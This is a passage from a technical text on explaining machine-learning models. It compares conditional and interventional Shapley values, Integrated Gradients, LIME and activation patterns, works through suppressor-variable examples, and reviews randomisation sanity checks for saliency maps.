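Consider f(x) = x1 once more, at the input (1, 1). Both features are standard normal, which means that they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Given that x2 is 1, the expected value of x1 is 0.8. The average outputs are:

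| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, x2 raises the expected output by 0.8 if added first and by nothing if added second, so its score is the average, 0.4. x1 raises it by 1 if added first and by 0.2 if added second, so its score is 0.6. In the interventional version, x1 raises the output by 1 in either order and x2 never changes it, so their scores are 1 and 0.

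For other correlations ρ, the conditional scores are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.99 they would be 0.505 and 0.495, so a reader could hardly tell from the scores which of the two features the model uses.

### The dispute over the two versions

Part of the trouble was that SHAP's original calculation did not match its definition. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, approximated them by assuming the features were independent, which gives the interventional version.

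In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned that assuming independence can lead to very wrong explanations, even of a linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP to handle dependent features and reported that their method came closer to the true Shapley values, by which they meant the conditional values. By that standard, the correct scores for f(x) = x1 are 0.6 and 0.4 rather than 1 and 0, so the method's greater accuracy can't be used to decide which version of Shapley values to aim for.

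In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that SHAP's definition, which uses conditional averages, was wrong and that the usual approximation to it was right. They wanted to discourage others from "improving" SHAP by computing the conditional averages more exactly. In their main example, two binary features always have the same value and the model uses only the first, yet the conditional version gives half the credit to the second.

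Their argument distinguishes a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The characteristics may influence each other in complicated ways, but the entered numbers don't, since an analyst can change one and leave the rest alone. The entered numbers are also the only causes of the output. To find the effect of setting some of them, the analyst should therefore draw the others from their usual joint distribution, as the interventional version does. This requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. The argument seems right about what the model computes, but for the same reason it doesn't show what would happen if the person's characteristics changed.

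Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) raised the same problem using axioms in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. People often justify Shapley values as the only scores with certain desirable properties. One of these, called Dummy, requires a score of zero for a member who never adds anything. Conditional Shapley values satisfy Dummy for the table of average outputs. In the example above, x2 raises the average from 0 to 0.8, so Dummy doesn't require its score to be zero. But they don't satisfy Dummy for the model, which is what the user wanted to understand.

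Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The fitting method gave seven of the features a weight of zero, but the conditional version gave those seven non-zero scores. Its scores were also extremely sensitive to small changes in the data, because each average was estimated from the training patients who matched the known features exactly. If every value in a patient's record is unique, any single feature identifies the patient. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to make the values unique and give sex the same score as body mass index. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

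One good argument for the conditional approach is that interventional averages include outputs for unrealistic inputs that the model was not trained on. Chen and colleagues attribute this objection to earlier work by Frye and colleagues, who also proposed using causal knowledge to decide which of several related features should get the credit.

Another argument is that an auditor may want to detect indirect influence. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the view that a feature has influence if the model could reconstruct it from other features. The classic case is redlining, in which a lender discriminates through a stand-in such as the neighbourhood. A conditional score for an applicant's race could then be high even though race is not an input to the model. This is useful information,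 but an auditor who has the race column can get it more easily by comparing the model's predictions across groups or checking how well the model's inputs predict race. Neither method presents an unused feature as part of the calculation.

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the interventional and conditional versions as a catch-22. The interventional version depends on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. The conditional version requires modeling how the features are related, in principle with a separate model for every possible set of known features, or 1,024 sets for ten features.

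The conditional version also requires deciding which features to include. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent coin flips, A and B, both come up heads, and 0 otherwise. The average output is 1/4, so when both are heads, A and B split the remaining 3/4 and get 0.375 each. If we add a column C that copies B but is ignored by the model, the formulas Kumar and colleagues derive for such copies give A a score of 0.417 and B and C 0.167 each. Adding the ignored copy lowers B's score and also changes A's, even though A and C are independent. The interventional scores would remain 0.375 for A and B, and 0 for C.

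The interventional version is better for determining whether the model uses a feature. The conditional version measures how much learning the feature's value changes the expected prediction, which depends on both the model and the data. A non-zero conditional score therefore can't show that the model uses the feature.

### Three experiments with both versions

Chen and colleagues compared interventional and conditional scores on real data. They trained a mortality model on the records of 25,535 people, using four features and leaving out body mass index. The interventional score for body mass index was zero for everyone. The researchers computed the conditional scores once for the model's four features and once with body mass index as a fifth. When it was included, body mass index got credit and the other features' scores became smaller, although the model and its predictions were the same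 both times. The problem of the ignored copy therefore also occurs in real health records.

In their second experiment, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their averages and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

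This result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is βi·(xi − μi), where βi is its weight and μi its average, and this is exactly how much the output falls when the average replaces the feature. Chen and colleagues measured the output of a logistic regression as the log-odds of default, and the model is linear on that scale, so no other ranking could have done better on this test. The experiment does show that the difference can be large in real lending data, though not that an applicant could make the changes.

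The conditional version did better in the third experiment. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and picked 40 genes at random. They simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 genes and adding noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes at every cutoff in the list.

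Lasso tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. Sometimes it picks the wrong one, and the interventional version then gives the right gene no credit, which is correct about the model but unhelpful to a biologist. The conditional version spreads the credit over the group, so the right gene gets a share even though the model ignores it.

Chen and colleagues found that the biologist could get a similar benefit by changing the model. Elastic Net, a relative of Lasso that tends to share weight among correlated features, found the genes about as well with interventional scores. Fitting it took seconds, while the calculations for the conditional version took six hours on a laptop. Changing the model seems better where possible, because the scores then describe a model that uses the whole group of correlated features.

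### Can a score show whether the model depends on a feature?

Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give a feature the model ignores a score of exactly zero. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these methods' scores do not, in general, show which features matter for a prediction.

Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline. A method is linear, in their sense, if it treats separate parts separately: when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own part would get alone. Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. (Conditional Shapley values don't have the second when features are correlated.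 For f(x) = x1 the part belonging to x2 is zero, but x2 gets 0.4.)

Suppose a user wants to know how the model behaves when one feature moves slightly from its present value, for instance whether the output changes at all. Bilodeau and colleagues consider any rule that answers such a question from the scores alone. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of detecting a dependence that exists, and its specificity is its probability of reporting no dependence when there is none. They prove that if each is measured in the worst case over all the models under consideration, the two can't add up to more than 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

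The idea of the proof fits into an example with one feature. Let the input be 0 and the baseline 3, and suppose that the user cares about values between −1 and 1. Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at f(0) − f(3). Now consider four functions, each of which continues in a straight line from its value at 1 to its value at 3:

| Between −1 and 1 | Value at the baseline | Score |
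|---|---|---|
| Flat, f(x) = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat, f(x) = 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Rising, f(x) = x | 0 | 0 |
| Rising, f(x) = x | −5 | 5 |

A function with a score of 0 can be either flat or rising in the region of interest, and so can one with a score of 5, because changing the function only outside that region can produce any score. The same construction works with many features. If the model uses only one of them, the linear property gives the others a score of zero, and completeness then determines the remaining score.

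This assumes that the baseline puts some weight on values outside the region and that the collection of possible models includes the bent functions. Neural networks of moderate size can represent these functions. Linear models can't, so their scores do reveal their weights.

The theorem is consistent with the exact zeros. In the second row of the table, the function is flat around the input and the feature still gets a score of 5, but the model uses the feature at larger values. If the model ignored the feature everywhere, the score would be zero, so an exact non-zero score from Integrated Gradients or interventional Shapley values proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. By the theorem, however, neither a non-zero score nor a zero proves whether the feature matters near this input. As an example of an inference that isn't valid in general, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a medical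 research team that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on patients' overall survival.

The methods covered by the theorem satisfy both requirements, but the user can learn little from the resulting scores. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

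Because training might never produce the functions behind a worst-case result, Bilodeau and colleagues also considered averages over a simple family, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for suitable baselines, the score and the slope had opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the functions. This makes the problem seem less unusual, although the result is for formulas with a random coefficient rather than trained networks.

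The plain gradient does better for very small changes to the input. If the region around the input is so small that the function is nearly straight inside it, the user can tell from the slope at the input whether the output changes there. Complete and linear methods can still fail in such a region because the distant baseline still affects their scores. How small the region must be depends on the model, and the user can't infer with certainty from a gradient how the output responds to larger changes, such as a 10% rise in an applicant's income.

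Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on attribution methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad. They used five tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images, and trained ten neural networks on each. For 20 test examples, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked if the attribution scores could predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

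SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

These results support the warning about distant baselines that follows from the theorem, but they are weaker evidence about LIME as most people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues drew LIME's perturbations from a narrow bell curve around the input and used no bins. With independent noise of equal size in every feature, the ridge penalty only shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so this version of LIME should rank features as SmoothGrad does, apart from sampling error. LIME's default version for tabular data, which uses bins and a wide spread of perturbations, might do worse. The image results are also hard to interpret, because each test concerned a single pixel, which usually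 has very little effect on a classifier's output.

The experiments also didn't test whether features the model ignores get credit. A feature counted as sensitive only if changing it made the output vary more than changing 80% of the other features did. The rest counted as insensitive, although the model could still be using them.

To find out whether a model's output near some input depends on a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing that feature repeatedly, holding the others fixed and watching the output. This can take many evaluations when several features might matter in combination. They calculate that for ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time and never report one that didn't exist. They assume a limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

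## Mathematical results on models that give weight to correlated features

An exact non-zero score from Integrated Gradients proves that the model uses a feature somewhere, but not that the feature is related to the target. The most accurate model possible may need an uninformative feature, and a method that describes this model correctly will then give the feature credit. Researchers have disagreed more about whether this is an error than about any other question on correlated inputs.

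### Why an accurate model gives weight to a suppressor

The argument comes from brain research. Neuroscientists train linear classifiers on recordings from many channels, such as scalp electrodes, to tell, for instance, whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. Many took a large weight on a channel as a sign that the brain region behind it was involved in the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a large weight doesn't imply this.

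In one of their examples, the first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. In their simulated data, the first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second had a correlation of 0.04, due to chance. The output of the best linear classifier had a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, and the classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first.

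The weights have to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and each channel's weight doesn't show how much of it serves each purpose. Weights on points in time can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity just before the stimulus as a baseline. Someone who reads the large weight on that earlier interval as a finding about the brain would wrongly conclude that the interval already contained information about the stimulus.

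Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extended the argument to neural networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They start from the earlier two-instrument example, where the best weights are 1 and −1. If the second instrument picks up the noise twice as strongly, the best weights become 1 and −0.5, although neither instrument's relation to the target has changed. The noise largely determines the direction of the weights, so the gradient of a linear model shows how to extract the signal but not which inputs contain it. Kindermans and colleagues add that no earlier method for deep networks, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, solves this example. They see little reason to trust a method on a network with millions of parameters if it fails on a linear model.

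They also looked for the effect in VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. For each neuron, they used its weights to estimate which part of its input was signal, removed that part, and measured how well a linear fit could still recover the neuron's output from the rest. In the first layer, this removed some of the information about the output. In higher layers, using the weights removed little more than using random directions, while using directions learned from the data removed far more. So the weights in a real network seem to mostly cancel noise. But the test only measures information about each neuron's output, so it doesn't show that any particular pixel is uninformative about the label.

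### The two-feature Gaussian case

In practice a second feature rarely records exactly the noise that disturbs the first. Wilming and colleagues analysed a case in which the two noises are only correlated. The target y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

x1 = y + η1

x2 = η2

The noise terms η1 and η2 follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, standard deviations s1 and s2, and correlation c. They are independent of y, so x2 is uninformative.

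The best guess at η1 from x2 is the regression line (c·s1/s2)·x2. Subtracting it from x1 gives

x1 − (c·s1/s2)·x2 = y + r

where r is the noise that remains. Its variance is s1²·(1 − c²), smaller than the original s1². Because the noise is Gaussian, r is also independent of x2, so x2 has nothing further to contribute. The best classifier therefore predicts class 1 whenever the left-hand side is positive. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any decision, and Wilming and colleagues scale them so that their squares add up to 1:

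w1 = a, w2 = −a·c·s1/s2, with a = (1 + (c·s1/s2)²)^(−1/2)

For s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the ratio c·s1/s2 is about 1.01, and the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The uninformative feature gets the weight that is slightly larger in magnitude. Using this feature along with x1 lowers the error rate from about 13% to about 3%. Any training procedure that finds the most accurate linear model will produce these weights, up to a common scale factor.

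### What the attribution methods report

In one case from class 1, noise has lowered x1 by 1.2, so x1 = −0.2, and the second feature, x2, is −1. x1 alone would give the wrong class. But x2 suggests that noise has lowered x1 by about 1.01, and the output is 0.70·(−0.2) − 0.71·(−1) = 0.57, which is correctly positive.

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.70 | −0.71 |
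| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| Interventional Shapley value | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad, which averages it over noisy copies of the input, returns the weights. The Integrated Gradients score is wj·(xj − x′j), where x′ is the baseline. (Wilming and colleagues print an expression with squared feature values, which doesn't follow from the definition.) The suppressor therefore gets a non-zero score whenever its value differs from the baseline. In this example, it gets more than all the credit for a correct prediction, and the only informative feature counts as evidence against that prediction.

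LIME does the same. With independent Gaussian perturbations, its surrogate recovers the model's weights up to a common factor. With LIME's default settings for tabular data, which sort x2's values into quartile bins, x2 gets a non-zero score at every input because no quartile of a normal distribution has the same mean as the whole distribution.

Surprisingly, the conditional Shapley value gives credit to the suppressor x2, so taking correlations between features into account is not enough to prevent this. If x2 is added first, it gets nothing, since knowing x2 alone doesn't change the expected output. If it is added after x1, it raises the expected output from −0.16 to 0.57, and its score is half of that increase.

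### The linear activation pattern

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a way to turn the weights into something a neuroscientist can interpret. A classifier is what they call a backward model, because it computes the signal from the channels. A forward model runs in the other direction and describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel:

xj = pj · f(x) + remainder

They proved that only one set of coefficients pj leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output. For a model with a single output, pj is the covariance of feature j with the output, divided by the output's variance. The division affects every feature equally, so people usually leave it out and call the covariances themselves the linear activation pattern:

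pattern of feature j = cov(xj, f(x))

A feature's weight is how much the output rises when that feature increases and the others stay fixed. The pattern shows whether a feature tends to be high when the output is high, with all the features varying together as they do in the data.

In the Gaussian case, the suppressor's component is

cov(x2, f) = w1·cov(x1, x2) + w2·var(x2) = a·c·s1·s2 − a·(c·s1/s2)·s2² = 0

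The weight on x2 has exactly the size that removes the correlation x1 would otherwise bring into the output. For the first feature,

cov(x1, f) = w1·var(x1) + w2·cov(x1, x2) = a·(1 + s1²) − a·c²·s1² = a·(1 + s1²·(1 − c²))

which is about 0.91 for the values above. The 1 in this formula is the variance of the signal y. Wilming and colleagues' published expression, a·s1²·(1 − c²), appears to leave it out. That would give about 0.20, which is the covariance within a single class. The zero for the suppressor is correct either way.

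Brain researchers still use this conversion. In *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, the researchers retrained their classifiers on the whole dataset and multiplied the weights by the features' covariance matrix before interpreting them.

Although the pattern avoids crediting features that are used but uninformative, it can credit features that the model ignores. For the model f(x) = x1 again, with two features of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the pattern is 1 for x1 and 0.8 for x2, which the model does not use. For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues show that each feature's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the target. An analyst could therefore compute the pattern without training a model, so in this case the pattern describes the data.

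The score of zero for x2 also depends on the model being well fitted. If training stopped early and left the weights at 1 and −0.5 in the Gaussian case, the pattern would give x2 a score of about 0.26, because the model would have cancelled only half of the noise that x2 can predict. That score correctly reflects that the output now varies with x2, but x2 is still unrelated to the target. The pattern is also limited to linear models and gives each feature one score for the whole dataset, not one for each prediction. Methods such as PatternLocal are designed to remove these restrictions.

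### The statistical association property

Wilming and colleagues therefore require a method to have the statistical association property, which means that it gives non-zero scores only to features associated with the target. In practice, "non-zero" has to mean larger than chance would explain. A single counterexample shows that a method lacks the property, and the Gaussian case provides one for every method in the table above and for LIME.

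No useful method that works only from the model's function can have this property. Suppose in a second dataset x1 averages 0.70 in class 1 and −0.70 in the other class, x2 averages −0.71 and 0.71, and the noise in the two features is independent and equally strong. The best weights are again 0.70 and −0.71, but here both features are informative and the model combines their evidence. A method that receives only the function and the input must return the same scores for both datasets, so it will either credit the suppressor in the first or deny credit to an informative feature in the second. Haufe and colleagues make the general point in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine independent evidence in another, so nobody can interpret the weights without knowing how the features are related.

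The property is a weak requirement in other respects. A method could satisfy it while giving every feature a score of zero, or while crediting an informative feature that the model ignores. Haufe and colleagues therefore present it as necessary but not sufficient.

The property is also all-or-nothing, although the problem is a matter of degree. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will seldom be perfectly unrelated to the target. Suppose x2 contains a trace of the signal, x2 = 0.1·y + η2, with everything else unchanged. The best weights become about 0.73 and −0.69, almost the same as before. But x2 is now informative, so the property permits credit for it. The misreading that the property was meant to prevent is still possible, because x2 is slightly higher in class 1 but has a negative weight, as the model still uses it mainly to cancel noise.

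Like the switches of the staircase lamp, pixels can fail the test even though they clearly matter. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that objects of every class may occupy the same positions in photographs, so each pixel on its own can have much the same distribution in all classes.

### Is the credit for a suppressor a mistake?

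Someone who wants to know how the model works could reject the requirement, because the model in the Gaussian case uses x2. Replacing x2 with its average in every row would raise the error from about 3% to about 13%, and a score of zero for x2 would hide this.

Once x1 is known, x2 is informative about the target, just as the size of the breakfast mattered once the glucose reading was known. The target and the noise both influence x1, so they become associated among cases with the same x1. Martin and Haufe call this kind of association collider bias and regard it as spurious. It is spurious as evidence about causes, but it does help predict the target, so on this view the credit given to x2 is correct.

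Haufe and colleagues reply with their doubt about the phrase "using a feature", which already arose with the two instruments. Their example here is

X1 = Y − X2

where X2 is independent of the target Y. The best model is f = X1 + X2, which equals Y. As a function, f depends on X2 with a slope of 1. As a quantity in the data, its output is independent of X2.

Suppose Y is the weight of a parcel, X1 is the reading on a faulty scale, and X2 is the amount by which the scale reads low. If the scale drifts, X1 and X2 change together and the model's output stays the same, but if a clerk mistypes the correction X2, the output changes. Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on X2 would not affect the output, but this is true only when the scale drifts.

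The Gaussian case is similar, even though the noise doesn't cancel completely. The output is a·(y + r), and both y and r are independent of x2, so knowing x2 doesn't help predict the output.

This reply shows that the phrase is ambiguous, but not that the credit is wrong. The output is independent of x2 only because the model reads x2 and subtracts the right amount, so it would be odd to say that the model doesn't use x2. If a classifier used x1 alone, its output would have a correlation of about 0.53 with x2.

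### Which purpose each criterion serves

An engineer needs to know that the function depends on x2. If the second sensor breaks or someone removes it to save money, the predictions will get worse, and an engineer relying on a score based on association with the target would not expect this. Wilming, Budding and colleagues grant that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging, but they think analyzing the model alone is insufficient even for that.

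Association is the better test for claims about the world. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues contrast a computer interface for paralysed patients, which only has to decode brain activity accurately, with a surgeon who must decide where to cut. A surgeon who relied on the classifier's weights could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. The activation pattern would be a better guide but not a sufficient one, because a region can be active during speech even if speech does not depend on it.

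An audit needs to establish both whether a feature is associated with the target and whether the model uses it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the marker. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease, or may distrust a good model because it seems to rely on something irrelevant. A score with the statistical association property would be zero for sex, because sex alone is not associated with the disease, and an auditor who relied on that score might think that deleting the column was harmless. But deleting it would leave the difference in the marker uncorrected, and the predictions would begin to differ by sex.

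Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that meet both criteria. The resulting list of features that are both used and informative is a sensible starting point for a scientist. However, combining the criteria this way would remove the suppressor from the auditor's list, and the trace of signal in the example above would be enough to put it back. Reporting the two results side by side seems better than merging them.

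The formulas prove that a suppressor can outrank an informative feature, but they don't show that this happens often. Wilming, Budding and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Redundant features

The best weights are unique with suppressors, but not when two features x1 and x2 are identical. The output is then (w1 + w2)·x1, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. The gradient and SmoothGrad give whichever split of that sum training happened to produce, and Integrated Gradients gives the same split, scaled by the input.

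When two features are identical, how a neural network splits weight between them can be an accident of the usual training method. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one in proportion to the slope of the error. The slopes for identical features are the same, so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and their difference keeps its random starting value. For example, if weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The two resulting models make exactly the same predictions on the data, but ranking the features by score puts a different one first in each model.

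A penalty on the weights can determine how weight is split between correlated columns, but the split it favours doesn't depend on the target. A ridge penalty favours the smallest weight vector that extracts the signal, as Kindermans and colleagues note for the case without structured noise. For two identical columns, that means equal weights. But if one column records a length in centimetres and the other records it in millimetres, the millimetre column needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same output. Under the ridge penalty, it then contributes 99% of the output. A Lasso penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, is the same for every split between identical columns in which neither weight is negative, so the split depends on the fitting algorithm.

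Features that are similar but not identical have unique best weights, but a finite dataset may not be enough to estimate them precisely. Suppose a linear model is fitted by least squares to two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. By the standard formula, the standard error of the difference between their weights is ten times as large as it would be if the features were uncorrelated, while the standard error of the sum is about 30% smaller. A new sample can therefore easily reverse the ranking of the two features while leaving their combined weight almost unchanged, so a single score for the pair is much more reliable than a score for each.

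The statistical association property does not favor any particular split of the weight between the two features. Both are informative, so every split satisfies it, including weights of 3 and −2. The activation pattern gives identical features equal scores however the weight is split, which is the right answer for someone who wants to know which measurements are related to the target.

The way a model splits weight between two identical sensors may be an accident of training, but it affects the output if their readings later differ. If the second sensor starts to read one unit too high, the output of a model with weights of 1 and 0 doesn't change. With weights of 0.5 each, the output is half a unit too high, and with weights of 3 and −2, it is two units too low.

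## Randomisation tests of whether a map depends on the model

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a map of gradients has to change when the weights do. A deep image classifier has many layers of weights between the pixels and the output. To get a cleaner map, some attribution methods alter the gradient as it passes back through these layers. Such a map might show the outline of a bird because the outline is in the photograph, regardless of what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model, which they called sanity checks.

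### The two tests

One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer down, until nothing the network learned is left. After each step, researchers compute a new map for the same image and compare it with the original. If the map explains what the trained network does, it should change.

In the other test, the researchers randomly shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. It can only do this by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

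Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). They used four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation of the pixels' scores;
- the same correlation after dropping the signs of the scores;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch;
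- the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps.

The last two were for photographs only. For comparison, the similarity between a gradient map and a map of pure noise was about zero on all four.

### Which maps changed

Most image networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. To compute a gradient, a program works backwards from the class score and sets the slope to zero at every inactive unit. Guided Backpropagation also sets every negative slope to zero, which gives much sharper pictures. GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where each unit still corresponds to a region of the image, and produces a coarse map of regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

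| Method | Map after the weights were randomised |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Changed strongly |
| SmoothGrad | Changed strongly, but some edges stayed visible |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Kept the outline of the object, while the signs of the scores changed |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Hardly changed |

SmoothGrad is usually counted as passing, including by Sarpong and Commey. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) agrees, but notes that SmoothGrad's map turned into "a noisy edge detector" rather than noise.

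The most striking failure involved a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same map for the trained network as for one with fully random weights. But Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the original code had kept these maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The original results therefore probably overstate the failure for fully random networks. Sixt and colleagues still found that the maps stayed the same when only the last layer was randomised, even though that layer determines which class the network predicts.

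Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which is software that marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. An edge detector does not use a classifier or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. People often expect the evidence to be at an object's edges, so someone who sees them highlighted may conclude that the network is using the right part of the image.

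### Why multiplying by the input preserves the outline

Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero if black is coded as 0. Suppose that four fifths of an image is black, as in a typical picture of a digit, and that the remaining pixels are equally bright. Suppose also that two networks have unrelated gradients, which are positive as often as negative. The rank correlation between their maps is zero if the signs are kept, but about 0.98 if the signs are dropped, because both maps are zero at the same pixels.

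The same pair of maps can fail the test badly or pass it perfectly, depending on whether the researcher keeps the signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly showing that Integrated Gradients passes once the signs are kept. That seems a fair defence of the scores, but it doesn't help someone who sees a digit in an unsigned map.

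Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, so the map looks similar whatever the model's weights are. They ran the tests on text classifiers too and concluded that the results for images don't transfer directly to text.

### How a gradient can find edges without training

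The gradient of a linear model with random weights is noise, so it can't show the outline of anything. The gradient of a convolutional network with random weights can, because the network applies the same small filter at every position in the image.

Take a single row of pixels and a network with one filter. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixel on the left by 2, the pixel itself by 1 and the pixel on the right by −1, and adds up the results. A ReLU turns negative sums into zero, and the output of the network is the total over all positions. The row has one edge, where the brightness jumps from 1 to 5:

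| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum before the ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The row continues in both directions with the same brightness. Each pixel affects three sums. Away from the edge all three are active, so the gradient is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, whether the area is dark or bright. At the edge one sum is negative and therefore inactive, which changes the gradient of the three pixels that feed into it. The gradient therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. A filter with weights of 1, 1 and 1 doesn't mark the edge, because no sum is negative and the gradient is 3 everywhere. But a network with many random filters will almost certainly contain some that mark edges.

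Adebayo and colleagues used a two-dimensional version of this argument to explain why gradient maps can look like the output of an edge detector. It probably also explains the edges left in SmoothGrad's maps. Averaging over noisy copies removes the speckle but leaves the part of the gradient that depends on the picture.

### Why Guided Backpropagation reconstructs the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a simple random network with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, rather than just its edges.

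Let y be a small patch of the image and w a filter whose entries are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The filter's unit is active if w·y, the sum of the products of their entries, is positive. Another random number V, with the same mean and standard deviation, connects the unit to the class score. Guided Backpropagation ignores inactive units and negative values of V, so on average a filter contributes

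E[max(V, 0)] · E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c²/2π) · y/|y|

where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, and |y| is the length of y. The filters are random, but those that respond to a patch tend to resemble it. Adding up many of them therefore gives back the patch, and the overlapping patches together give back the image. The plain gradient keeps the negative values of V. Its first factor is then E[V], which is zero, so only noise remains.

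Nie and colleagues estimate that for patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The small patch size matters, because in a network where every unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse reconstruction than 64 filters in a convolutional network.

In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial, because the filters have learned to respond to certain patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out of the map. The map therefore depends on the weights of the convolutional layers, but hardly at all on the class. When Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", the gradient map changed a lot but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

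Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for the failure of several other methods, including a common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP distributes the class score backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. The variant passes back only positive contributions, which at each layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries.

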